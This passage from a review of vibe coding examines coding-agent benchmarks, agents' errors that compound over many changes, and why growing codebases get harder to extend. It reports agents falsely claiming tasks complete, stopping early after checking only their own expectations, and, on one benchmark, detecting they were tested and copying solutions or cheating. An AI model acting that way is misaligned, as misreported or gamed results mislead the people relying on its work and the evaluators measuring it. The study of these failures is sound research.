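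*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a larger review, covers 266 sources, 146 of them directly about vibe coding. Its evidence on errors that build up over a session, and on cycles of patching and repair, comes mainly from blogs and similar material. The review doesn't settle the matter because it measures how widely people report a problem, which depends partly on how often they repeat one another.

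### Thresholds of size and time

Bentes puts the limit at 5,000 lines, while Giga's *The AI Coding Complexity Wall*, an undated company page, puts it between 40,000 and 60,000. Red Hat's *The uncomfortable truth about vibe coding* (2026) gives a limit in time instead, at about three months.

The two line counts differ by a factor of 8 to 12, and neither converts neatly into months. At Tavares's average pace, a project would pass 5,000 lines on its first day and 60,000 on its fifth. After three months it would have more than a million. PragDave ran into trouble after 18 hours of work on existing code. *The Vibes Don't Scale* (Stack, 2026) counts pull requests (proposed sets of changes) and describes a gradual loss of understanding rather than a sudden wall. After about two hundred pull requests, the codebase has drifted so that every test still passes, but nobody can tell which design decisions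 were deliberate.

Neither Giga nor Red Hat presents data. Giga offers readers a "complexity audit", so it benefits if they believe their projects are about to stall. It also concedes that the threshold varies with a project's architecture and tools. Red Hat's author, Todd Wardzinski, recommends writing specifications and lists four tools for it. He tells the three-month story about "you", while the projects he describes as his own take weekends.

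Selection bias makes any such figure hard to trust. Consultants mostly see projects in trouble, and PragDave notes that nobody ever hired him to help one that was flourishing. Cate (2026) makes much the same admission at the start of *Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory*. Cate was called in to help a hiring marketplace that had outgrown Bubble and Airtable, tools for building software without writing code. Its data had become too hard to manage, and stabilising it took the company's only full-time engineer until April. Products built quickly could therefore outgrow their foundations even without a coding agent. Published line counts are biased in the other direction, because people like to report enormous ones and those who stalled at 3,000 lines have none to report.

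The dates of the models matter at least as much. Bentes wrote in March 2025, before all three of the jumps that Willison describes. Red Hat published Wardzinski's article in February 2026, but it says Karpathy coined "vibe coding" earlier that year. He coined the term in 2025, so Wardzinski probably wrote at least part of the article then. In Fast Company's 2025 article *The vibe coding hangover is upon us*, PayPal engineer Jack Zante Hays said that tools hit a "complexity ceiling" beyond a certain size, but he didn't give a number. He also said that many such criticisms applied to older tools, and that Claude Code had lately become better at changing only the code he pointed it to.

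None of the people who suggest these thresholds has measured one. DAPLab comes closest, with its observation about the number of files. SlopCodeBench, the benchmark Horthy cites, measures how code gets worse as agents keep changing it, not how large a project can get.

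## Does agent-written code get harder to extend with each change?

Agents do worse at later changes to their own code than at early ones, and the later changes cost more. Much of the decline seems to come from mistakes in earlier changes. In one recent benchmark, agents whose earlier work was correct kept succeeding at about the same rate. There is less evidence that working but badly organised code slows agents down, although the best-known benchmark in this area was designed to measure that effect.

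### SlopCodeBench

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one task in a codebase that people wrote, then reset everything for the next task. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with their own earlier decisions. It has 36 programming problems split into 196 checkpoints, three to eight per problem. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint, then extends its own code to meet a new specification at each later one.

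One of the problems is a tool for searching source code, which grows over five checkpoints:

1. The tool searches Python files for exact text or for a simple text pattern.
2. It also searches JavaScript and C++ files.
3. It can search by the structure of the code, for example for every call to a certain function, whatever the call contains.
4. It accepts more elaborate search rules and can rewrite the code it finds.
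5. It also handles Go, Rust and Java.

The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the design. If it scatters Python-specific logic through the first version, it will have to rework the program at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. Keeping all the language-dependent code in one place makes adding a new language a much smaller job.

The agent starts each checkpoint with a fresh conversation, so it has only the existing code and the new specification to go on. It never sees the tests or their results, and nobody points out its mistakes. Orlanski and colleagues report three success rates:

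- The core rate counts checkpoints where the program passes every test of behaviour that the specification states or shows.
- The isolated rate also requires the program to pass the checkpoint's other hidden tests, which cover edge cases and error handling.
- The strict rate requires all of that, plus every test from earlier checkpoints.

Suppose the search tool's second version finds JavaScript matches correctly but mishandles a badly written rule. It could pass the core measure but fail the isolated one. If it handles everything new but no longer finds matches inside Python comments, it passes the isolated measure but fails the strict one.

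None of the 15 models in the paper solved any problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict rate, at 14.8%. Across the models, the core rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. The isolated rate fell proportionally more, from about 26% to under 7%, going by the ratios in the paper. The cost per checkpoint rose 2.2-fold. Longer conversations can't explain this increase, because each checkpoint began with a new conversation.

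Newer models have improved the strict rate only slightly. These runs come from the November 2026 leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, published by a company that helped fund the research:

| Model (effort setting) | Strict | Isolated | Core | Cost per checkpoint | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (high) | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | $0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | $1.51 | 0.49 |
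| Claude Fable 5.1 (extra high) | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | $7.91 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium) | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | $0.99 | 0.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra (extra high) | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | $3.87 | 0.56 |

On SlopCodeBench's strict measure, GPT-6 Astra passed three more of the 196 checkpoints than GPT-5.5. The best score on Vibe Code Bench rose much more over the same period, partly because an app there earns credit for each workflow that works, while a SlopCodeBench checkpoint fails if any test fails.

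### Erosion and verbosity

The last column of the table is a measure of how badly organised the code is. Orlanski and colleagues had seen agents patch new logic into existing functions instead of spreading it over several smaller ones. To measure this, they first give each function a "mass":

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

CC stands for cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of places where the code can branch. The square root keeps sheer length from dominating the result. Erosion is then the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose the theatre's ticket program had three functions:

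| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the price | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Handle the checkout | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| Format the receipt | 3 | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

Only the checkout function is above the cut-off, so erosion is 120 ÷ 145, or 0.83. If an agent split that function into two, each with a CC of 6 or 7, erosion would drop to zero, even though the program would behave the same way and contain as many decision points. In a small program, one function near the cut-off can change the score a lot.

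The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once.

Erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The clearest example is a command-line tool that Claude Opus 4.7 extended over eight checkpoints. Its main function grew from 38 lines to 240, and that function's cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, the function had seven near-identical pairs of branches, one for each option, where a programmer would normally have written one shared helper.

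Handwritten code also gets messier with age, so Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks. Agents' code had twice the erosion of the human code (an average of 0.68 against 0.34) and 2.3 times the verbosity (0.44 against 0.19). Erosion rose over time in about half (53%) of the human projects that had enough history to check.

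The paper also reports that erosion grows five times as fast per step in agents' code as in people's, but the steps aren't comparable. For agents, a step is a checkpoint, and even late checkpoints changed lines equal to about 30% of the program. For people, a step is the gap between two commits sampled from a project's history, and a few commits to a large project may barely change a percentage such as erosion.

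The comparison of levels is more reliable, though it isn't entirely fair to the agents. People have kept maintaining the human projects, while the agents were instructed to meet the specification, with the note "That is all you need to do."

### Prompts that ask for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two other prompts on three GPT models. The "anti-slop" prompt lists habits to avoid, such as oversized functions, heavy nesting and needless defensive checks. The other is an instruction to plan before writing code.

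With the anti-slop prompt, erosion was 34% lower for GPT-5.3-Codex, 45% lower for GPT-5.4 and 58% lower for GPT-5.5, while verbosity was 28% to 36% lower. These figures match the paper's table of averages over whole runs. Elsewhere, the body of the paper puts the largest reductions at 62.3% for erosion and 34.8% for verbosity. The abstract describes a reduction in initial erosion and verbosity of "up to a third", which is about right for verbosity but well below the effect on erosion.

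In most cases the code started cleaner but then got worse at about the same pace. The exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code became slightly cleaner from start to finish.

Cleaner code did not make the agents more successful. The average strict rate fell by 2.4 points with the anti-slop prompt and by 3.6 points with the planning prompt, and checkpoints cost 12% more on average. The anti-slop prompt may have lowered the rate partly because it discourages defensive checks, while some hidden tests cover error handling. The differences are small, since 2.4 points is about five checkpoints.

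Tangled code does not seem to be the main reason for failure, since halving the erosion did not help with later checkpoints. Correlations in the paper's appendix support this. A program's erosion had almost no correlation with whether the next checkpoint passed (−0.018) and a weak one with that checkpoint's cost (0.167). The program's length was more strongly correlated with both passing (−0.212) and cost (0.502). Longer programs therefore cost more to extend and failed somewhat more often, but programs whose complexity was concentrated in a few big functions did not fail noticeably more than others.

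SlopCodeBench is better evidence that agents write increasingly messy code than that the mess makes them fail. Messy code may still cause failures that these results don't show. The programs went through at most eight rounds of change, and technical debt may take longer to cause problems. The erosion measure may also not capture the kinds of mess that matter most to an agent.

### Other reasons for the falling scores

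The strict rate would fall over time even if the code never got harder to extend. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of meeting each checkpoint's new requirements and never repairs an old mistake. On the strict measure, it would pass the first checkpoint 50% of the time, the second 25% and the fifth about 3%.

First checkpoints make up 36 of the 196 checkpoints, or 18%. An agent that solved all of those and no others would beat every model on the leaderboard. GPT-5.5 passed no checkpoints on the strict measure in half of the problems.

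The hidden tests are also an obstacle because they include edge cases that the agent has to work out from the specification. GPT-5.5 got the stated behaviour right at 67% of checkpoints but passed all of the new tests at only 28%. Someone who tried the program on the specification's own examples would usually have seen it work.

The fall in the core rate is harder to dismiss, since that rate excludes edge cases and tests from earlier checkpoints. But later checkpoints may be harder. In the code-search problem, for example, searching by structure is harder than searching for text because it requires analysing the grammar of several programming languages. Orlanski and colleagues also counted all remaining checkpoints as failures when a run crashed or failed partway through a problem, which lowers the later scores.

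Researchers could separate these effects by giving agents the same late checkpoint twice, once on top of their own code and once on top of good code. SlopCodeBench has no such control. By design, it never replaces the agent's code with a reference solution, because doing so would remove the effect of the agent's early decisions.

### The same change on clean code

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reorganises stretches of history from seven mature open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of development such as a new feature. It compares a continuous condition, in which the agent works through a project's milestones on top of its own earlier changes, with an independent condition, in which the agent starts each milestone from the project's real code at that point.

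The score for a milestone combines the share of required new tests that pass with how many test results improved rather than broke. An agent that fixes eight of ten required tests but breaks eight others scores 0.64. The leading models of early 2026 scored above 80% on independent milestones, but the best score on continuous ones was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 93% to 21%.

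The milestones are the same in both conditions, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. But the starting code differs, since the project's real code is well organised and correct, while the agent's own code may be neither. The agents in the continuous condition also worked in one long session, which could have contributed.

Deng and colleagues found some evidence that errors matter most. Agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate, but damage to existing features built up. One early mistake could make tests fail at dozens of later milestones, and some bugs stopped later tests from running.

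They also measured effort by comparing how many turns agents took on a milestone when working from their own code and from clean code. For most of the sequence, agents needed about as many turns on their own code, or fewer, probably because they were already familiar with it. For these models, effort rose only towards the end, after errors had accumulated, when some agents edited frantically and others gave up early.

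*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, isolates the effect of flawed starting code more directly. It gave agents the same request and the same hidden tests, but started them either from the original codebase or machine, or from the work of a different agent that had wrongly reported the task complete. Success rates from the second starting point were 21 to 54 percentage points lower on one set of tasks and 21 to 35 points lower on another. The five models tested included GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

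The inherited work was often nearly right. On the first set of tasks, the typical starting point already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Yet agents did better when they wrote everything themselves. In most of the failed runs that began with inherited work on those tasks, the agent ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start. In one case, an agent looked over the inherited changes, ran the project's own tests and submitted without editing a single file. It left 11 tests failing, all of which it had passed when starting clean.

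The agents in this experiment had to finish an old request rather than add a new feature, and they had no warning that anything was wrong. A vibe coder would create much the same situation by opening a new session and asking for a feature that supposedly already exists.

### When the earlier steps were right

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the effect of earlier errors from the effect of earlier changes themselves. The researchers took 73 features from the histories of 53 open-source projects and split each into 2 to 10 stages. In one example, the agent first adds a command that starts a job, then one that starts a job and waits for it, and then support for uploaded files. The agent builds each stage on its own earlier code and never learns whether the previous stage passed.

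The ten agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the features worked in full at the end. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 83.6% of first stages and getting 49.3% of features to work in full. Features with five or more stages almost never worked in full.

Agents got a stage's new behaviour right 70.2% of the time when the previous stage had passed, compared with 22.6% when it had failed. The gap remained large, at 72.6% against 29.0%, when Wang and colleagues controlled for feature difficulty by comparing different agents on the same stage of the same feature. They traced 72.9% of failures in later stages at least partly to a defect from an earlier stage.

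Among runs that had passed every earlier stage, the success rate did not decline. It stayed between about 67% and 78% from the second stage on. This is the best evidence against the idea that each change makes the next one harder even when the earlier ones worked.

The evidence is not conclusive, because the runs that reached the later stages were more likely to involve good agents and easy features, which could hide a decline. Features also averaged only 3.6 stages, and people wrote most of the surrounding code. A codebase written entirely by an agent might behave differently after fifty changes.

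Agents rarely corrected the earlier errors. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent showed no sign of noticing the problem. When agents did notice, they fixed it in 34 of 50 cases. Their own tests were little help. Even when these all passed at the end of the stage after a failed one, the hidden tests of that stage's new behaviour passed only 24.5% of the time.

A person who tried out each stage could have caught some of these errors. Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of delegation, from telling the agent how to fix a failure to saying nothing about earlier stages, and they tested only the last. Vibe coders usually do a little more, because they report the faults they can see. Their projects should hold up better than these scores suggest when errors are visible, and about as badly when they are not. The results are also a good reason to check each feature thoroughly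 before asking for the next.

### Longer chains of work

Very low scores on long tasks don't necessarily show that agents reach a point where they can no longer extend the code. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026) tested nine models on 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, with a budget of two to four hours for each step. In one task, the agent writes a Java program that runs Lua code, then updates it for each new version of Lua from 5.1 to 5.5. About half of the tasks start from nothing and the rest from existing open-source code.

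An attempt counts as a success only if every step passes. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate, at 18.5%, and on 38 of the tasks, every model failed all four attempts.

The average task has just over eight steps. If every step were equally hard and an agent passed each one 82% of the time, it would complete about 19% of such tasks. The overall rate is therefore consistent with steady performance across steps. That rate still matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent alone for days, because small chances of error at each step add up to a large chance of a faulty result. Most of the checks also retest earlier behaviour, so an agent can't pass by breaking old features to add new ones.

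Zeng and colleagues observed that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. Dan Luu and others described the same behavior in their own projects.

### Changes that work and changes that are well designed

These pass rates measure whether a change works, not whether it is well made. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* grades both separately. Its 100 tasks come from 12 open-source projects and are written like messages to a colleague. In one, the agent has to find out why a database's backlog keeps growing until someone restarts the system, and fix it.

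A change earns a "basic" pass if it behaves correctly. For a "tasteful" pass it must also meet a rubric for the task, avoid bloat, follow the project's conventions and compare reasonably well with an expert's solution. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge the quality, with thresholds that Snorkel AI checked against human reviewers. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was in first place on the tasteful measure:

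| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Share of working changes that were also tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |

More than a third of Claude Opus 5.5's working changes fell short on design, and a vibe coder would have accepted them because they worked. The newest models do better than those of early 2026, but the share of working changes that are also well designed hasn't risen steadily.

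Judgments of taste depend heavily on how the test is run. GPT-5.5's tasteful rate on Senior SWE-Bench was 15.9% in early July (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*) and 29.5% by the end of the month. In between, Snorkel AI started running each task three times, replaced its single judge with a panel and changed which tasks counted (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*). Gaps of a few points between models therefore mean little.

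Some models also detect that they are being tested. In July, Claude Fable 5 showed signs of this in 49% of trials, often while looking for an existing solution to copy. Snorkel AI responded by restricting internet access and excluding tasks on which any agent had successfully cheated.

The benchmark is evidence against the strongest version of the claim about a wall. Its 12 projects range from 148,000 to 3.8 million lines of code, far above the limits of 5,000 to 60,000 lines that practitioners have suggested, and the best agents still made working changes about 60% of the time. But experienced engineers had built and maintained those projects, and each agent made only one change before the codebase was reset. The scores don't measure how the same projects would look after a hundred such changes, a third of them badly designed.

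## Why does a growing codebase make prompting harder?

The best-supported explanation is that an agent gets something slightly wrong, nobody notices, and later requests build on the mistake. People have proposed at least five other explanations: the agent reads only part of the code, the code doesn't record the reasons behind it, parts of the code interact, agents duplicate what already exists, and the owner stops understanding the program. The evidence for these is uneven, and better models will help with some of these problems more than others.

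Suppose a freelance illustrator has vibe-coded an app for sending invoices. It started with three features and now has 40, including search, PDF copies, tax exports and nightly reminders about unpaid invoices. Each invoice includes the ID of the user who created it, and each page shows only the logged-in user's invoices, though so far she has been the only user.

Then she takes on a partner, Sam, and a bookkeeper. She types: "Let Sam and our bookkeeper use this too. We share all clients and invoices. The bookkeeper can look but not change anything." This would have been a small job when the program had three features, but now nearly every part of it depends on there being only one user.

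### The agent reads only part of the code

Agents find code mainly by searching for words. Here an agent might search for "user_id", find 30 matches and change each one to look for the team's invoices. But the code for the nightly reminders uses "owner", because the agent wrote it in a different session. The search misses that code, so reminders still go out only for the illustrator's own invoices, not Sam's.

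Agents usually open a small part of a project. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) reports that agents came across about 50 different files per task but opened only 6.5 of them. That was often enough, since the agents had a high success rate.

Agents can also read less of the existing code as work continues. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents five related requests in a row in real Python libraries. Agents looked at 83.6% of the existing functions they needed for the first request, but only 35.4% for the fifth. Each request began a new session, so the agents couldn't have remembered code they had read earlier. The four models tested included GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.3, but none of the strongest current models.

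An agent could load the whole codebase instead of searching it, if it fits in the context window, but a model may handle a long input less reliably than a short one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines a model's effective context length as the largest input at which the model meets a set standard of reliability on a particular kind of work. For code changes that depend on several files, the effective length can be far below the advertised window.

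Older models performed much worse on long inputs. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) cites one whose score on a software engineering benchmark fell from 29% to 3% as the input grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. In *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?*, a 2025 slide deck from a Stanford research group, Denisov-Blanch gives this problem as one reason AI's productivity gains shrink in large codebases. But his chart of the shrinking gains is labeled "Illustrative", and his figure of a 50% loss at 32,000 tokens comes from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

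Newer results suggest that length matters most when a task needs information from many places. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 6,550 questions about long texts of many kinds. Moving from a fairly short text to a fairly long one was associated with a drop of 2.0 percentage points when the relevant passages were scattered, and 1.1 points when they were close together. Two points is a small effect, though the paper calls the decline for scattered evidence sharp. The study also shows only an association, because it didn't vary the length of a text while keeping the question the same.

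The effect looks larger in a test on code. *WitnessGym* (2026) asks agents to write a test that exposes a planted bug. In one experiment, the bug was always a reversed condition, but the amount of code involved in reaching it varied. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of cases with the least code and 52% with the most, even though it received the relevant code without having to search for it. The agent apparently had trouble working through a longer sequence of steps, a problem that a bigger context window wouldn't fix.

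Sometimes agents fail with a long prompt because it lacks information they need, not because of its length. In an experiment in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), agents succeeded with a short description of a project and failed completely with a long one that left out some exact names the task required. Once the researchers added those names to the long description, without removing its filler, the agents did as well as with the short one.

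When the harness summarises a long session, it might shorten the instruction "can look but not change anything" to "added bookkeeper access". Losing that restriction could easily cause a mistake, but such losses can't be the main reason projects get harder to extend, since results on SlopCodeBench declined even when each checkpoint began with a new conversation.

### The code doesn't record the reasons

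The illustrator's accountant once told her that no two invoices may share a number. The app has always followed this rule, although the rule isn't written anywhere in its code. To number a new invoice, the code adds one to the highest number among the user's own invoices, which never produces a duplicate when there is only one user.

Once Sam joins, the same code numbers his invoices separately from hers, and soon there are two invoices numbered 104. The accountant's rule isn't in the numbering code, so an agent that read every line of it would still have to ask about the rule or guess it from general knowledge of invoicing.

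The evidence that larger projects depend more on unstated knowledge is indirect. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 reviewers' comments on agents' proposed changes in 2,034 GitHub projects. In 6.5% of the comments, the reviewer named something that already existed elsewhere in the project, such as a function the agent should have used. The odds of such a comment were 1.35 times as high in a project with ten times as many code files, which would raise a rate of 6.5% to about 8.6%.

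The increase is modest, and Farrag found a similar one for changes made by people. Bigger projects may therefore require more background knowledge from people and agents alike. His method counts only comments that name a piece of code, so it would miss a reviewer's comment such as "our accountant doesn't allow that."

Teams can write their rules into a file that the agent reads at the start of each session. According to research that Farrag cites, such files change success on benchmarks very little and raise costs. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* gives a possible reason, which is that a description's usefulness depends on whether it contains the particular fact the task needs. To include the numbering rule, the illustrator would have to think of it before it caused trouble, and she would have little reason to if the program had always obeyed it.

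### Features interact

With *n* features there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so going from 10 features to 40 raises the number from 45 to 780.

A single request involves fewer than 780 pairs of features. Adding team accounts as the 41st feature creates 40 new pairs, one with each existing feature. The app now also has two levels of access, so a thorough tester would have to check each of the 40 features twice, for a total of 80 checks. When the app had three features, the same change would have required six.

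Most of the pairs are harmless, but team accounts conflict with the "delete my account" button. The button removes every record with the user's ID, which made sense while there was one user. If Sam leaves and deletes his account, he also deletes the invoices he sent to shared clients. The illustrator could test the two features separately and find that both work.

It is hard to show that agents struggle with interactions rather than with size in general. *RepoReasoner* (2026) comes fairly close by asking models to work out what code spread over several files will do. Even when the models received exactly the code they needed, they failed on nearly a third of the tasks. The models tested were mostly older and open-weight ones, such as DeepSeek-R1. DAPLab found that agents' awareness of a codebase got worse as the number of files grew, which is also consistent with interactions being the problem.

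Agents can work much better on one project than on another of the same size. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' proposed changes took to resolve. Projects differed more for agents' changes than for people's, and the characteristics the researchers measured didn't explain why. A tangled project could well be harder for an agent than a larger, well-organized one, but the study doesn't establish that.

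### Small errors add up

If each change to a program has a 98% chance of being safe, the chance that all changes are safe is about 82% for 10 changes, 36% for 50 (0.98^50), and 13% for 100. An agent that rarely makes mistakes will therefore probably make at least one in a project of ordinary length.

This calculation assumes that every change is equally risky and doesn't affect the next. But errors may cluster. If 98% of changes are good, a project of 50 changes has one bad change on average. If bad changes always came in groups of five, 80% of these projects would have none, instead of 36%. But an unnoticed error can also make later ones more likely.

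Tests and repairs reduce the effective error rate. If the owner or the agent catches and fixes three-quarters of bad changes before the next request, the rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the chance that 50 changes are all safe rises to 78%. This assumes the repairs don't break anything.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested how well agents build on the code left by earlier requests. It used the histories of 140 Python projects to create 280 chains of 20 requests each. Ten agents worked through every chain, starting a new conversation for each request and continuing from the code the previous one had left. Hidden tests checked the code after each request, but the agents never learned whether they had passed. On average, agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but finished only 51% of the chains with every hidden test passing.

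Cuadron and Gupta put the failure rate at 3% to 6% per request. Compounded over 20 requests, that rate would leave 29% to 54% of attempts free of any error. In their results, the actual share of attempts with no failed request and no regression was close to this, ranging from 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 56% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Regressions alone were rarer. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, a later request broke a test that had been passing. If the risk was the same for each of the 20 requests, each had about a 1.3% to 2.8% chance of causing a regression, so 98% is a realistic estimate of the chance that a current agent's change breaks nothing.

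The independence assumption fails in both of the ways described above. Errors cluster: on the first attempt, all ten models finished 16% of the chains and none of them finished another 16%. If the models had failed independently, Cuadron and Gupta would have expected less than one such chain. Errors also lead to more errors, as the failure rates for the next request show:

| Model | On people's code | On its own checked code | After 0 failures | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 or more |
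|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.5% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 8.1% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.2% | 8.8% | 4.2% | 7.8% | 14.0% | 38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% | 11.8% | 15.6% | 19.0% |

Some of the increase could be because difficult chains have both more failures and harder requests. To rule this out, Cuadron and Gupta also compared how agents handled the same request on different starting code. Agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they started from broken code than when they started from the developers' own version.

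The first two columns show that once an agent's code had passed the hidden tests, it was nearly as good a base for the next request as code written by people, with a gap of no more than four points for any model tested. Similarly, in FeatureArc, agents kept succeeding at about the same rate as long as their earlier stages were right. In both experiments, unnoticed errors did much more damage than having an agent write the code.

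Without feedback, agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. When Cuadron and Gupta told an agent that verification had failed and let it try once more, the share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59% on average. However, the extra repairs also raised the share of chains that suffered a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points.

The illustrator can't send such a message about Sam's missing reminders, because an unsent email leaves nothing on the screen. A month later she asks for a late fee to apply after the second reminder. The agent builds this correctly, and it works for her clients. Sam's clients never get a second reminder, so the fee never applies to them. Two features now fail for Sam's clients, and the illustrator can't see the cause in either one.

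### Agents add code instead of restructuring it

The cleanest way to add team accounts is to restructure the program so that invoices belong to the business instead of a person, and every page uses one function to decide who may see or change them. That means editing a lot of working code. An agent can finish sooner by adding separate permission checks to the search page, the PDF page and the tax export. If the illustrator later wants to hide drafts from the bookkeeper, the agent has to find and change all three checks.

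Ma and colleagues measured how often agents duplicate existing functions. They counted a function as duplicated when the agent didn't use it but wrote new code that called at least 80% of the same underlying functions. After five requests, 50.8% of the projects contained at least one duplicate, while the share of tests passed barely changed.

Agents reused their own earlier functions less over time, from 83.9% of those they could have built on at the second request to 69.1% at the fifth. This is a better sign of a worsening habit than that duplication figure, which includes all earlier duplicates and so can only rise. The figure was already 13.8% after the first request, and a constant 13.8% risk at each request would bring it to 52% after five, so it doesn't show that duplication speeds up.

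Agents knew about the functions, so the drop must have another cause. Each request listed the functions and encouraged agents to use them, and agents opened nearly all of them. Agents also did no better with the full source code of their earlier work than with no record of it, so bigger context windows are unlikely to solve this problem.

Duplication is well documented, and Orlanski and colleagues found far more of it in agents' code than in people's. It is less clear how much duplication hinders later requests, since Cuadron and Gupta found that checked agent code held up well as a base for further work. However, their chains of requests stopped at 20, and a duplicate causes trouble only when someone needs to change every copy.

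Agents also write many of the tests that should catch their mistakes. Suppose the agent reads "can look but not change anything" as a rule about the text of an invoice, and lets the bookkeeper mark invoices as paid. It then writes a test called "bookkeeper can mark an invoice as paid", which passes as long as the mistake remains. If a later agent fixes the permission, the test will fail and may lead that agent to undo the fix. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) warns that wrong expectations in a test can misdirect a repair, though such tests can also help an agent find faults.

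In two recent experiments, an agent's own passing tests were weak evidence that its work was correct. In FeatureArc, Wang and colleagues found that when an agent's own tests passed, the hidden tests passed only 52.7% of the time. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but these tests barely lowered the chance of an error. Asking a model to review finished work didn't help much either, since models correctly judged whether an implementation was right 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

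One way to check a program's tests is to break the program on purpose. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) gives the example of changing a "less than" sign to "greater than" and seeing whether any test fails. If none does, the tests weren't checking that line. This method would expose tests that check too little, but not the bookkeeper test, which checks for the wrong behavior. Someone who knows what the bookkeeper should be allowed to do has to catch that mistake.

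### People stop understanding the program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Peter Naur (1985) argued that programmers' main product is a theory rather than the program's text. By "theory" he meant the programmers' own understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world. A programmer with the theory can explain which part of the world each piece of code corresponds to, justify why the code is as it is, and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought no documentation could fully convey these abilities.

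His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group had written a compiler that worked very well, and a second group set out to extend it. The second group had the complete code, extensive notes on the design, and advice from the first group. Even so, several of the patches it proposed would have destroyed the compiler's structure. The first group spotted these at once and suggested simple alternatives within the existing design. Other programmers later took over without the first group's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but "amorphous additions" had made it useless.

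In the invoicing app, someone with the theory would see that the code used the user's ID to identify the business. That worked while the illustrator was the whole business, but once she had a partner, the invoices, numbering and reminders needed to belong to the business rather than to a user. Seeing this would have prevented the duplicate numbers, the missing reminders and the loss of Sam's invoices.

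Naur said that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may keep running, and people notice its death only when nobody can respond intelligently to a request for change. By this definition, a fully vibe-coded program may never have been alive, since no person ever had a theory of it. Naur also said that rebuilding a theory from documents alone was "strictly impossible", and advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch.

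The strongest form of that claim now looks wrong, at least for getting a change to work. The agents in BOBA began every request with no memory of the project and usually succeeded when the existing code was sound. But Naur expected that many different changes would work. He worried that only some would fit the design and that the rest would slowly ruin it. BOBA's tests check only behaviour, so its pass rates can't settle this. Senior SWE-Bench offers some support for Naur, since more than a third of the leading agent's working changes fell short on design.

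People also seem to learn less about code when AI writes it for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial at Anthropic with 52 programmers, most of them fairly junior. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

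Anthropic's summary gives average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. Either way the difference is large, and it was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter:

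| Way of using AI | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
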